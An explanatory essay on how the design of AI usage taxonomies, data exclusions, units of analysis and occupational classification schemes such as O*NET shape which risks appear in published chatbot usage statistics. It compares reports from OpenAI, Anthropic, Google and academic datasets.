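# How the choice of usage taxonomy shapes which AI risks become visible

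## What a usage taxonomy is and how it turns conversations into statistics

A usage taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting records of AI use so that analysts can count them. The records are mostly logs of what people typed into systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and how the systems replied. An analyst assigns each record a category, perhaps "writing", "computer programming" or "self-harm", and reports the percentage of records in each category. AI companies publish these percentages for their own products, and academic researchers calculate them from smaller collections of conversations.

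Most earlier AI needed no usage statistics. Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues point out in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* (2026) that developers built a predictive model for one task, such as filtering spam, so its use was obvious from its design. A general-purpose chatbot can draft a contract, explain a rash or play a character in a game, and its design doesn't show which of these people ask for. A high benchmark score in mathematical reasoning shows that a model can do mathematics, but not whether people ask it to, and it reveals little about the harms of whatever they do ask for. Finding out how people use a chatbot requires asking them or examining the logs. Balayn and colleagues reviewed 111 public documents from the major developers and found more about potential uses than actual ones, and hardly anything on where or when people use the systems.

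The difficulty with sorting long predates chatbots. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how institutions had classified diseases, nursing work and, under apartheid, people by race. They concluded that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another", and that whoever designs a classification decides what it makes visible. They called this inescapable, and also an ethical choice.

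Bowker and Star's clearest case was nursing. Medical records had no entries for much of what nurses did, and hospitals included its cost in the price of the room. A team at the University of Iowa listed 336 nursing interventions, from epidural pain relief to help with coughing, so that hospitals could record the work, compare it and put a cost on it. But a manager who can see each task can also monitor it, or give the supposedly unskilled tasks to someone else. They also found that the limits of a classification can have mundane causes. The first international list of diseases had about 200 entries because that was how many would fit on the census sheets of the time.

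### From chat log to published percentage

Google has described its procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, set out to map what people do with the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google Search, and the Gemini API, through which other companies' programs send requests to the model.

The initial sample contained roughly five million interactions from each of the three products, all from 6 to 19 April 2026. Because some products are busier than others, the team later weighted the results to match the real traffic.

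The team then excluded requests of fewer than ten tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), requests from Google's internal accounts, and prompts to which the model gave no response, for example because they broke Google's usage policies. Filters also redacted contact details, financial records and health information from what remained. Decisions about what to count set the denominator for every later percentage, and they can matter more than any later step. The share of Gemini use that is for work, for example, depends on which products are included. In the two chat products, it was 14%. In the API, it was at least 90% in 84% of the 106 countries with data, though the team reached that figure partly by assuming that all paid requests were work.

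A percentage also depends on the unit of analysis, the thing that gets one label. This may be a message, a conversation, a user or, where an AI system carries out tasks by itself, an action. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* reports that the AI Observatory, an academic project that pools conversations from seven existing datasets, holds 85,633 turns (a prompt with its reply) in 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users. If 500 of those users had each told a chatbot in a single turn that life felt pointless, an analyst could truthfully report this as 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations or 10% of users.

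Published reports count different units. The report that introduced OpenAI's Signals data series (OpenAI, 2026) gives shares of messages. Google's team counted whole conversations in the chat products and single requests in the API. Comparing percentages between companies is therefore risky even where the category names match.

At this scale, the labelling is done by an LLM classifier, a language model instructed to assign each unit to a category, and it makes mistakes. Google's pipeline first sorts conversations into work and non-work. A model then writes a short summary of each conversation, keeping only the details that the later categories require. Software groups similar summaries into clusters. A Gemini model matches each work cluster to an entry in an official list of occupations and their tasks, and each non-work cluster to an entry in an official list of daily activities. The model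 must choose exactly one branch at each level, so the scheme is single-label. In a multi-label scheme, a unit gets every category that applies.

Anything that fits no other category goes into a residual one, usually called "other". The designers of the disease classification that Bowker and Star studied sensibly spread "not elsewhere classified" categories across the lower levels and allowed none at the top, so that uncertain cases would not pile up in one place. Usage reports don't always do this. OpenAI's chart of conversation topics has an "Other" category alongside the main headings.

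Aggregation is simple: analysts add up the labels, apply the weights and divide by the denominator. Before publication, they also remove groups that fall below a minimum size, called a suppression threshold. Google's team discarded every cluster with fewer than ten different users and applied the same minimum to any combination of variables, such as one occupation in one country. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Anthropic's system for the same job, describes minimums for both accounts and conversations. OpenAI withholds small groups and adds a little random noise to the rest. Removing small groups protects privacy, since a description of what three people asked may identify them, but it also means that nine people with the same unusual and dangerous question can leave no trace in the results.

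### The main families of scheme

Schemes based on occupational tasks match a conversation to something people do in a job, usually an entry in O\*NET. This US government database covers about 20,000 activities in over 900 occupations, according to *Where can AI be used?* (Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues, 2026). Economists like these schemes because the same codes link to data on wages and employment.

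Topic schemes sort by what a conversation is about. OpenAI's headings include writing, practical guidance, seeking information, technical help and self-expression.

Intent schemes sort by what the user wants from the exchange. OpenAI uses "Asking" for requests for information or advice, "Doing" for requests that ChatGPT perform a task, and "Expressing" for messages that are neither. Its *How people are using ChatGPT* put the shares in 2025 at 49%, 40% and 11%.

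A harm taxonomy lists kinds of damage or rule violation, and the analyst checks conversations or the model's replies against the list. Most conversations match nothing on it, so the analyst focuses on the few that match something.

Clustering instead groups similar conversations first, and a model then names the groups, as in Clio. Similarity depends on the facet, the single question asked about every conversation, such as "what task is the user working on?"

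The first four taxonomies are fixed, meaning their categories were written before the sorting began. Real systems often combine different types of taxonomy. Google's system, for example, clusters conversations and then assigns the clusters to categories from fixed lists.

### One conversation, sorted five ways

In an invented example, a hospital nurse asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a painkiller for a patient with failing kidneys. The nurse then asks two follow-up questions, one about the patient's weight and one about the time between doses. In a fourth message, the nurse thanks the chatbot, mentions working a sixth night shift in a row, and adds that everything has felt hopeless lately.

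| Family | What an analyst would record | Risk that becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational tasks | A nurse checking medication | Job change: part of nursing work now passes through a chatbot |
| Topics | Health or medicines | Medical error: people bring dosing questions to a chatbot |
| Intents | Asking, three times; Expressing, once | Reliance on advice, and so medical error, though nothing marks the advice as medical |
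| Harms | A possible sign of self-harm, if the list has that entry and covers users' messages | Self-harm |
| Clusters | "Checking drug doses for patients" or "shift workers describing exhaustion" | Medical error or self-harm, depending on the facet |

Every row describes the conversation fairly. An economist studying whether chatbots are changing hospital work has no use for the fourth message, and a suicide-prevention team has little use for the first three.

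The entries also depend on choices from the earlier steps. If each conversation gets one label, three messages about a painkiller will probably outweigh one about despair, and the intent row is reduced to "Asking". If the nurse had used Gemini, the classifier would presumably have classified the conversation as work. The summary would then cover the professional task and the specialised knowledge and tools involved, but not the hopelessness. The clustering and labelling that follow use only the summaries.

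The table omits whether the dose was right and what time the conversation took place. Topics and tasks show that people are exposed to possible medical error, but somebody would have to check the answers to learn whether any error occurred. The time of day might worry a hospital more than anything else in the record. An analyst can keep it as a separate field, as Iscenko and colleagues did. They found that nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government consultations in their data took place outside nine-to-five hours. They present that as a benefit because people can get help when offices are closed, but the same figure could equally prompt a discussion of tired people taking medical advice at night.

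### Four ways a harm disappears

A harm can disappear from usage statistics because the data exclude it, the taxonomy has no category for it, it is counted under a broad category, or the analyst chose the wrong unit of analysis.

Conversations can be excluded deliberately or as a side effect of an earlier label. Google's team deliberately left out prompts that got no response, since there was no exchange to classify. Those prompts include some of the plainest attempts at misuse, so a low count of misuse in the remaining data would be poor evidence that few people try. Exclusion was a side effect in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a study of undesirable chatbot behaviour that looked for violations in the later turns of 55,207 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. A language model first judged whether each user message belonged to the study's domain, and inspection of a conversation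 ended at the first message that failed. Only 9.6% of second messages passed, because the model labelled most follow-up questions as information seeking. The search therefore reached the second turn in roughly 5,300 conversations, and later turns in even fewer. Inspection of the nurse's conversation would have ended well before the fourth message, because the earlier messages only sought information.

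If a taxonomy has no category for a type of use, the statistics contain no number for it, and readers can easily mistake the missing number for zero. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared its own measurements of political conversation with AI providers' usage reports and found that those reports do not estimate political content. A reader worried about chatbots and elections therefore can't learn from the reports whether the problem is large or small.

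Folding is harder to notice because the conversations are in the data and correctly labelled. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about 29% of ChatGPT interactions are "practical guidance", which covers personalised advice, ideas and help with everyday tasks. Advice on a workout and advice on how to stop taking a medicine could both belong there. If the second kind doubled from a small base, the 29% figure would barely change. Tutoring is easier to track because the same summary reports that part of the category separately, at roughly 10% of all messages.

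Counting the wrong unit can hide a harm that exists only at another level. Tamkin and colleagues give the example of coordinated misuse, which is invisible in any one conversation. Anthropic used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were generating search-engine spam with the free version of Claude. The same problem arises with a single person over time. If the nurse comes back every night for three months and gradually stops talking to anyone else, a count of conversations shows about ninety short, harmless exchanges, while a count of users might show one person in trouble. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) likens population-level usage studies to satellite images of a continent, which show forests and cities but not life on the streets.

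These losses add up. A conversation that is not excluded can still be assigned to a broad category, and one with a precise label can still fall below the suppression threshold. A published share therefore differs from prevalence, the true share of units that belong to a category, by an amount that readers cannot work out from the published figure alone.

### Why a share is not a risk

Bowker and Star mention a long-standing disagreement between public health officials, who care about even one case of plague, and statisticians, for whom one case is not relevant. Usage reports reflect the statisticians' view because they rank categories by size, which makes small categories look unimportant.

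The best-known example concerns emotional support. A *Harvard Business Review* article that drew on online forums such as Reddit and Quora had named "Therapy and Companionship" as the top use of generative AI. In September 2025, *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, automatically classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. In this OpenAI data, the corresponding category, "Relationships and Personal Reflection", made up 1.9% of messages. One of the study's co-authors used the classification to answer the article in the post *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*. United Nations University's summary accordingly lists "AI is our therapist or companion" among the myths about ChatGPT.

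As a correction about the most common use, this is sound: forum posts are a poor sample of what people do in private, and the logs are a better one. It is no evidence about harm, though. For that, at least four quantities matter:

expected harm = N × s × p × d

Here N is the number of messages in a given period, s is the category's share of them, p is the probability that a message in the category leads to harm, and d is the severity of that harm. A usage report supplies s and sometimes N. Estimates of p and d have to come from other sources, such as clinical studies or incident records. Both can differ between categories by far more than s does. For coding questions, for example, d is usually small, because a mistake typically means someone loses an afternoon of work.

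The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day as of July 2025. If 1.9% of those concerned relationships and personal reflection, that makes about 49 million messages a day. The great majority are surely harmless, and some will have helped the writer. But if one in ten thousand came from a person in danger, there would be nearly 5,000 such messages a day. That rate is hypothetical, and no usage report gives the real one.

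The share also doesn't measure how many people are involved. Forty-nine million messages could come from 49 million people who each wrote once, or from one million who each wrote 49 times, and a clinician would think very differently about the two. Changes in the share over time can mislead too. If total traffic doubled while the share fell from 1.9% to 1.5%, a chart of shares would show the category shrinking, even though the number of messages had risen from 49 million to 78 million a day.

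## Deciding which conversations are counted

Before sorting conversations by topic or task, an analyst chooses which ones to count, which sets the denominator. This step is itself a classification, in which the analyst, often using an LLM classifier, labels each conversation as included or excluded. Reports usually chart the topics but mention the excluded conversations only in a line of the methods section, if at all.

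### The AI Observatory and Anthropic's work filter

The AI Observatory looked at what one such filter leaves out. Anka Reuel, a computer science PhD candidate at Stanford, and Shayne Longpre, a recent PhD graduate of the MIT Media Lab, led the project with researchers from several institutions. Guo reported in August 2026 that they objected to AI companies releasing only the usage data they want people to see, which no independent source can confirm. They therefore built their own dataset from conversations that earlier researchers had collected with users' consent. Its 24,521 conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and, according to Guo, involve 52 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

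Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and work, began by keeping only conversations about work. The Observatory team had access to the conversations in its own pool, so it could apply the same filter and examine what was removed. The filter reportedly removed 48% of the conversations, which would be about 11,800.

Secondhand summaries of the study also compare rates of harassment, sexual content and illicit content, but it is unclear whether they compare removed conversations with kept ones or with the whole pool. The same data can give a ninefold difference on the first comparison and less than a twofold difference on the second, so the rates mean little until it is clear which comparison was made.

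The Observatory's topic categories give some idea of what a work filter is likely to remove. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) applied them to three public datasets: WildChat; LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a site where visitors compare models; and ShareGPT, chats that ChatGPT users chose to share. In each dataset, between 35% and 37% of conversations touched on health and relationships, and 3% to 9% included role-play. A conversation could have several labels, so some of these were also about work, like the nurse's question about a painkiller. But a conversation about the user's own illness or marriage would be unlikely to pass a work filter.

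The category "adult and illicit content" varied far more, from 1.8% of conversations in ShareGPT to 4.6% in WildChat and 10.4% in LMSYS. Because the categories and the classifier were the same for all three datasets, most of that nearly sixfold gap must come from who used each service, what they agreed to share and what the datasets' makers removed.

For the same reason, the 48% applies to the Observatory's pool and can't be assumed to hold for Claude's traffic. People in the pool had agreed to hand over their chats. *ShareChat* (2025), a paper introducing another public dataset, lists "observer bias" among the weaknesses of collections that ask for consent beforehand, and notes that users typically agree in exchange for access to the service. Someone who has just accepted that strangers may read the chat might leave out something private, such as an affair.

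Adjusting the mix of topics doesn't fix the problem either. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to predict which of seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's side. It was right 53% of the time, against 14% by chance. They then selected conversations from pairs of datasets so that both groups had the same mix of functions, topics and follow-up types, and similar lengths. The classifier still identified the right dataset in 75% to 83% of cases, against 50% by chance. Groups of conversations with the same mix of categories can therefore still differ in ways the categories don't capture.

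Anthropic's data suggest that keeping only work conversations would remove a similar proportion of Claude conversations. Anthropic's March 2026 report put personal use at 42%, according to *I read the AI usage reports so you* by thecontextwindowpodcast. The filter would also remove coursework, which Anthropic counts separately.

### When a filter for work is right

The companies have a good case for filtering, because removing conversations unrelated to work makes a study of work more accurate. Anthropic's *Economic Tasks AI Paper* set out to measure AI use "across different tasks in the economy" by matching conversations to O\*NET. A conversation about a break-up isn't part of the user's job. If the classifier had to match it to a task anyway, it might assign it to a counsellor's task, and the statistics would then show Claude being used in a profession that had nothing to do with the exchange.

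Anthropic was also open about this step. Deep Ganguli, who leads its societal impacts team, said in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the team took about a million conversations from seven days and kept "only conversations that are actually about work".

The same article nevertheless reported that the largest category, computing work, made up 37.2% "of queries sent to Claude". That percentage is a share of work conversations only if Anthropic calculated it after filtering. In that case, if the filter removed 48% of Claude's traffic, as it reportedly did of the Observatory's pool, and none of the removed conversations were computing work, the category's share of all Claude conversations would be 0.52 × 37.2%, or about 19%.

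Readers can test for a misreading by stating the full denominator, as in "of one week's work-related Claude conversations, 37.2% concerned computing". The figure still supports an economist's conclusion about which jobs use Claude, but not a conclusion about what people do with Claude in general. It gives even less support for concluding that people rarely use Claude for sexual or illicit purposes, because the filter had removed most of the conversations where such use would appear.

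Comparisons between companies can mislead when their studies count different sets of conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published usage studies, and *OpenAI’s ChatGPT dominates personal uses* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude had "the edge in business". But OpenAI's study covered only the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. It left out the Business, Enterprise and Education plans and all API traffic. Anthropic's data came from both Claude.ai and its API, whose traffic Anthropic describes as mostly from businesses. Leaving out one company's business customers and including the other's would produce such a gap even if the two customer bases behaved identically. The difference may well be real, though, since Claude is popular with programmers.

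The subtitle of OpenAI's announcement describes a study of "consumer ChatGPT usage". But the title, *How people are using ChatGPT*, leaves out that limit, and more people see a title than a subtitle.

Even someone who knows a study's exclusions well can draw a broad conclusion from it. David Deming, a co-author of the OpenAI study, told the Harvard Gazette that ChatGPT use was "more wholesome" than he had expected, though he also pointed out that the study excluded minors. The study also excluded banned accounts, so part of the wholesomeness came from how the sample was chosen.

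Anthropic has since adopted a better method, labelling conversations as personal, educational or work in its January 2026 Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026). Economists can still select the work conversations, and other readers can see how many conversations are not for work. Analysts who can label conversations have little reason to discard them.

### Other exclusions

A work filter is unusually easy to notice because it has a name and an obvious purpose. Most other exclusions look like housekeeping.

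Besides business traffic, OpenAI's 2025 study excluded messages from logged-out users, deleted or banned accounts, people under 18 and anyone who had opted out of having their chats used for training. Privacy is a good reason for several of these exclusions. But banned accounts are where OpenAI itself found serious misuse, and people who opt out of training may have more sensitive things to discuss than people who don't. The Harvard Gazette reported that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the daily messages. Heavy use probably starts before 18, but schools and parents can't learn anything about children from the study.

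**Business products and APIs.** Some of the missing business use appears in separate reports. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes chats with Microsoft's M365 Copilot, which millions of people in more than a million companies use each week, almost entirely for work. API traffic is harder to characterise. When someone talks to a companion app built on another company's model, the conversation passes through the model developer's API and is not counted in the statistics for the developer's own chatbot.

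Such traffic can include a lot of role-play. Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Open-source models handled about 30% of the tokens, and 52% of that share was role-play, so role-play on open-source models alone made up about 16% of all tokens. Because the study counts tokens, one long story weighs as much as many short questions, and people may choose open-source models because they want fewer restrictions. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about Google's assumption that all paid API requests are work.

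Researchers often keep only English conversations because their classifiers work best in English, or because they need to read the examples themselves. English accounts for only about a third of the queries in Google's data, according to Iscenko and colleagues, so an English-only study of that data would leave out most of the queries. Such a study couldn't reveal whether a model's safeguards were weaker in Hindi or Portuguese.

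The public version of WildChat's larger release leaves out conversations that an automated filter flagged as toxic. This removes about a third of the collection, reducing it from about 4.8 million conversations to about 3.2 million. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) takes its 37,845 conversations from the public version. It can describe how some Australians write, study and look for advice, but it can't be used to estimate how many of them use a chatbot for abuse. The filter may also remove conversations in which people describe abuse they have suffered, because the vocabulary is similar.

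LMSYS-Chat-1M instead attaches moderation labels to messages so that researchers can decide for themselves which conversations to count. This may be one reason why Suh and Chang found more than twice as much adult and illicit content in it as in WildChat. Their copy of WildChat held 837,989 of roughly 1.04 million conversations and apparently left out the flagged ones.

Independent researchers add their own filters. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with the 1,039,785 conversations in the first WildChat release and kept the 478,498 in English. It then dropped those that ended in an immediate refusal and those that WildChat's metadata marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 from the rest. These choices are sensible for a study of how chatbots fail in ordinary use, but they mean that its failure rates don't cover sexual conversations or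 attempts to break a model's safeguards.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses 249,834 conversations from Claude.ai. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations (at most about 13,000) for breaking its usage policies. Their removal hardly affects what the paper measures, such as friction, politeness and how much users learn, but anyone reusing the data to study misuse would be missing most of the relevant conversations.

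Anthropic's September 2025 report used Claude.ai conversations from 4 to 11 August, when many schools and universities are closed. A week in October might have contained more homework and more cheating. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) explains that the company has since begun sampling some conversations every day. After the other steps, suppression thresholds like those in the system Tamkin and colleagues describe remove groups of conversations that are too small to publish.

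### Where the erotic writing went

The regular usage reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give no figure for erotic use, so it is hard to tell whether analysts excluded it or counted it under another name. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from the first WildChat release. They found that more than a third involved generating fiction, including original stories, role-play, fan fiction and erotica. Users were especially drawn to fan fiction and erotica, and much of the fiction was directly erotic.

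Erotic conversations may have been excluded from the statistics. A filter that keeps only work-related conversations removes almost all of them by design, and a policy check or an account ban can remove more. Alternatively, they may have been counted under a general category. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* uses main headings that match OpenAI's, and its "Writing" topic includes a category called "Write Fiction", which would cover both a bedtime story and an erotic one.

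The more likely explanation depends on the company. Omission is enough to explain Anthropic's early figures, because they covered only work. OpenAI's study kept non-work messages from adults whose accounts were in good standing, so if those people wrote erotic stories, the classifier probably counted them as fiction or something similarly broad. Readers can't check either explanation from the published shares. A count of removed conversations by reason would test for omission, and a breakdown of the fiction category would test whether it includes erotic stories.

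Fiction may also be less common in the companies' products than in WildChat, which gave people free and anonymous access to a chatbot. A small number of heavy users dominate the fiction there. Gupta and colleagues call some of them "infinite story demanders" because they request variations on one story for weeks or months. One user made more than 30 similar requests for a tale about a time-travelling news editor named Meredith Lexington. A third of conversations therefore doesn't mean a third of users, and WildChat can't provide a rate for ChatGPT as a whole. It does show that this use is common enough to merit a line in a chart.

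Much erotic fiction harms nobody. But a regulator concerned about sexual stories involving real people, or about children using a chatbot to write them, would first need to know how much erotic use there is and on which products. The regular reports don't provide this information.

### How a harm's share changes when half the conversations go

The effect of a filter depends on two quantities: how much it removes overall, and how much of the harm it removes. If h is the harm's share of all conversations, r the fraction of conversations removed and q the fraction of harmful conversations removed, then

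published share = h × (1 − q) / (1 − r)

Take an invented set of 100,000 conversations, in 2,000 of which someone uses a chatbot to write harassing messages. The prevalence is 2%.

| What the filter removes | Conversations left | Harassing conversations left | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.0% |
| Half of everything, at random | 50,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Half of everything, including 90% of the harassment | 50,000 | 200 | 0.4% |
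| Half of everything, including 10% of the harassment | 50,000 | 1,800 | 3.6% |
| 5% of everything, including 90% of the harassment | 95,000 | 200 | 0.2% |

Dropping half the conversations at random doesn't change the share that involve harassment, but a filter that keeps only work conversations can. If most harassment targets former partners and classmates, the filter removes most of it, and the published share falls to a fifth of the true one. If most of it targets colleagues, the share rises. The filter that removes only 5% of conversations distorts the share most, because the conversations it removes are rule violations.

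The example also shows that the ratio depends on which groups are compared. When the filter removes half the conversations and 90% of the harassment, 3.6% of the removed conversations are harassing. That is nine times the rate among the kept conversations (0.4%), but only 1.8 times the rate in the full set (2%). If a filter removes a share r of the conversations, the rate among those removed can be at most 1/r times the rate in the full set. For a filter that removes 48%, that limit is about 2.1, so any larger ratio must come from a comparison with the kept conversations.

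Readers who know what share of conversations a filter removed can at least calculate limits on the true share of harmful ones. If r is the share removed and p is the published harmful share, the true share lies between p × (1 − r), if none of the removed conversations were harmful, and p × (1 − r) + r, if all of them were. For the 5% filter, the range is 0.2% to 5.2%, which is wide but usable. For the filter that removes half the conversations and leaves a published share of 0.4%, the range is 0.2% to 50.2%, which is too wide to be useful.

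A small audit would reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the company labels a random 1,000 of the 50,000 removed conversations and finds that 36 are harassing. Averaging that 3.6% rate with the 0.4% rate among the conversations it kept gives an estimate of 2% for the full set, with a margin of about 0.6 percentage points if the labels are right. A company that already classifies millions of conversations could do this with modest effort, and it could publish the result without releasing any conversations.

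### Questions to ask of a denominator

1. Which products and subscription plans do the data cover, and do they include the API?
2. Whose conversations did the analysts leave out? Minors, banned accounts and people who opted out of training are the groups to look for first.
3. Which dates and languages do the data cover?
4. Did a filter for work, toxicity or policy violations run before the main classification, and what did it do with conversations that were only partly about work?
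5. How many conversations did each step remove, and has anyone examined a sample of them?
6. Would the harm in question make a conversation more likely to fail one of those filters? If so, a low share is weak evidence that the harm is rare.
7. Does the sentence that quotes the figure name the denominator that the analysts used, or a larger one such as "ChatGPT use" or "how people use AI"?

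## Sorting by occupation and work task

Economists who study usage data mostly want to know which jobs AI will change, so they sort conversations by the work people are doing. Most use the same official list of occupations and tasks, O\*NET. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026), a review for the centre that develops O\*NET, covers 19 core studies of AI's effect on work, 16 of which used O\*NET data.

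### How O\*NET is built

O\*NET describes each occupation by a list of tasks specific to that occupation. Work activities sit above the tasks and are worded generally enough to fit many occupations. The 2,040 detailed activities are grouped into 332 intermediate ones, which are grouped into 37 broad ones.

For example, one of an economist's tasks is to compile and analyse data to explain economic events and forecast market trends. This task falls under the intermediate activity "Analyze market or industry conditions", which 29 occupations share, including economists, marketing managers, credit analysts and political scientists.

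Labelling a conversation with a task also assigns it to an occupation, whereas labelling it with an activity leaves the occupation open. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used activities in *Working with AI*, their study of Microsoft's chatbot, partly because programming requests are hard to assign to one occupation. More than 30 occupations, including data scientists and web developers, have their own programming tasks, and a request to fix some code rarely reveals which of those jobs the user has. The list of 332 activities has a single entry for programming.

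### How three companies match chats to the list

Anthropic assigns each conversation one task. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, did this for a million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Nearly 20,000 task statements are too many to compare with a conversation at once, so the team arranged them in a tree, and the classifier followed its branches to a single task. The results were similar when the team allowed several tasks per conversation.

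Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft took 200,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample, and users had rated the other half with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An LLM classifier checked each conversation against all 332 activities and assigned every one that applied, which could be several or none. A conversation that matches two activities counts as half a conversation for each.

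They also classified each conversation twice, once by what the user wanted and once by what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, but the AI's action is to train someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

OpenAI assigns one activity to each message. Its classifier reads the message together with the ten before it and picks from the same 332 activities, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Google's ATLAS study labels whole clusters instead.

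The nurse's questions about a painkiller would probably look different in each company's data. Anthropic would count the conversation once, under a task that might be a nurse's or a pharmacist's. Microsoft would record gathering medical information as the user's goal and some form of advising as the AI's action. OpenAI would count each of the three dosing questions separately.

### Where AI enters work

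Computing is the largest category in Anthropic's data. In the study by Handa and colleagues, computing's share was 37.2%, and arts, design and media came second with 10.3%. Computing still accounted for 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, according to the March 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026). But usage had become more varied, with the ten most common tasks making up 19% of conversations, down from 24% three months earlier.

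Part of that change came from programmers moving to Claude Code, whose traffic runs through the API. Anthropic expects work that moves to the API to change sooner, because people are less involved there. The same edition reported that the shares of two kinds of API use had at least doubled in three months. These were automated sales outreach and automated trading, which includes monitoring markets and proposing investments. A financial regulator might care about the trading figure for reasons unrelated to jobs.

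In Microsoft's Copilot data, people most often wanted to gather information, write or communicate with others, but the AI was often teaching or advising. Recording the AI's actions as well as the users' goals makes it easier to see that people may be relying on its advice. An analyst who recorded only the goals might conclude that people were using Copilot as a search engine.

Google's data show that manual trades use AI too. Iscenko and colleagues found more than ten thousand conversations about mechanics' work on cars, such as testing components, rewiring systems and inspecting parts for wear. In most conversations about manual tasks, users asked for information, so the classification makes sense even though a chatbot can't do the physical work.

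Figures for how deeply AI has entered occupations need more care because studies count tasks differently. In Anthropic's first study, Handa and colleagues reported that about 36% of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. The figure was about 49% in Anthropic's March 2026 report and around 30% in Google's. Anthropic's first study counted a task once it appeared in 15 conversations from five accounts, while Google required 25 users. Anthropic's newer figure also combines all its reports so far, so a task that appeared in one of them stays in the count.

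Tomlinson and colleagues found that moving such cut-offs changed the results considerably, so they use their own score only to compare occupations with each other. The score combines how much of an occupation's work appears in the chats, how often the AI completes that work, and how much of each activity it can handle. It is sensible to limit the other studies to such comparisons too, because their data can support the claim that AI reaches more of a market researcher's tasks than a midwife's, but not a precise count of the occupations that AI has "entered".

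### Delegation or collaboration

A task label doesn't show how much of the work the user hands over. Anthropic therefore also sorts conversations into five types of interaction, grouped as automation or augmentation. Automation covers "directive" conversations, in which the user simply asks for a result, and "feedback loops", such as asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. Augmentation covers working on a task together over several steps, checking work, and learning.

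In the first study, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% automation. Automation overtook augmentation later in 2025, but Anthropic reported that by November augmentation led again, 52% to 45%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, gives 53% for augmentation in February 2026. Automation was far more common among businesses using the API, at 77% of their use in the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's index.

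Google's results seem to contradict this. Iscenko and colleagues found that users tried to automate a task from end to end in fewer than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work. This work, such as design or testing a hypothesis, relies on judgement. The share was more than a quarter for routine cognitive work, which follows rules that someone could write down.

Much of this gap probably comes from the two companies' definitions. The table applies both schemes to some of the examples the companies give. Where a company hasn't classified an example itself, the table uses the label that best fits that company's definitions.

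| Request | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a document | Automation | Task automation, if translating is the whole job task |
| Edit an email, then make it more casual | Automation | Review and refinement |
| Verify certain transactions for a tax return | Automation, if the user hands this over | Partial drafting and generation |
| Explain how to carry out a repair | Augmentation | Information retrieval and learning |

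Anthropic labels a use by how much the user contributes to the request, while Google labels it by how much of the O\*NET task the AI completes. If a lawyer asks for a finished clause and pastes it into a contract, this is automation under Anthropic's definition, but under Google's the AI has completed only part of the drafting task.

The two figures also cover different work. Google's "under 10%" applies only to non-routine cognitive tasks, which make up about 65% of its work-related interactions. Routine cognitive tasks make up another 21%. If the automation share was 30% for routine cognitive tasks and 10% for everything else, the overall figure would be about 14%. That is still far below Anthropic's 45%, so the choice of denominator explains only a small part of the gap.

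The unit of analysis may explain more. Google's classifier labelled summaries of clusters, and Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that one cluster can contain several intents. Suppose users delegate a whole task in 300 of a cluster's 1,000 conversations and ask for partial drafts in the rest. If the classifier labels the cluster "Partial Drafting and Generation", none of those 300 count as automation. The error could go the other way, but if delegation is the minority intent in most clusters, the automation total will be too low.

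Google couldn't classify paid API requests because it had no access to their content, and Anthropic's figures suggest that delegation is most common in such requests. Product design also affects how much people delegate. In Anthropic's June 2026 edition, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

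Labelling the same conversations under both schemes would show how much of the gap is due to definitions. Until someone does that, Google's result is poor evidence that people rarely delegate, and Anthropic's is poor evidence that AI completes nearly half of the job tasks people bring to it.

The choice also affects estimates of which jobs are at risk. Anthropic's measure of "observed exposure" estimates how much of each occupation's work AI already does. It gives automated use full weight and augmentative use half. Classifying email editing as automation rather than augmentation can therefore double its contribution to an occupation's score.

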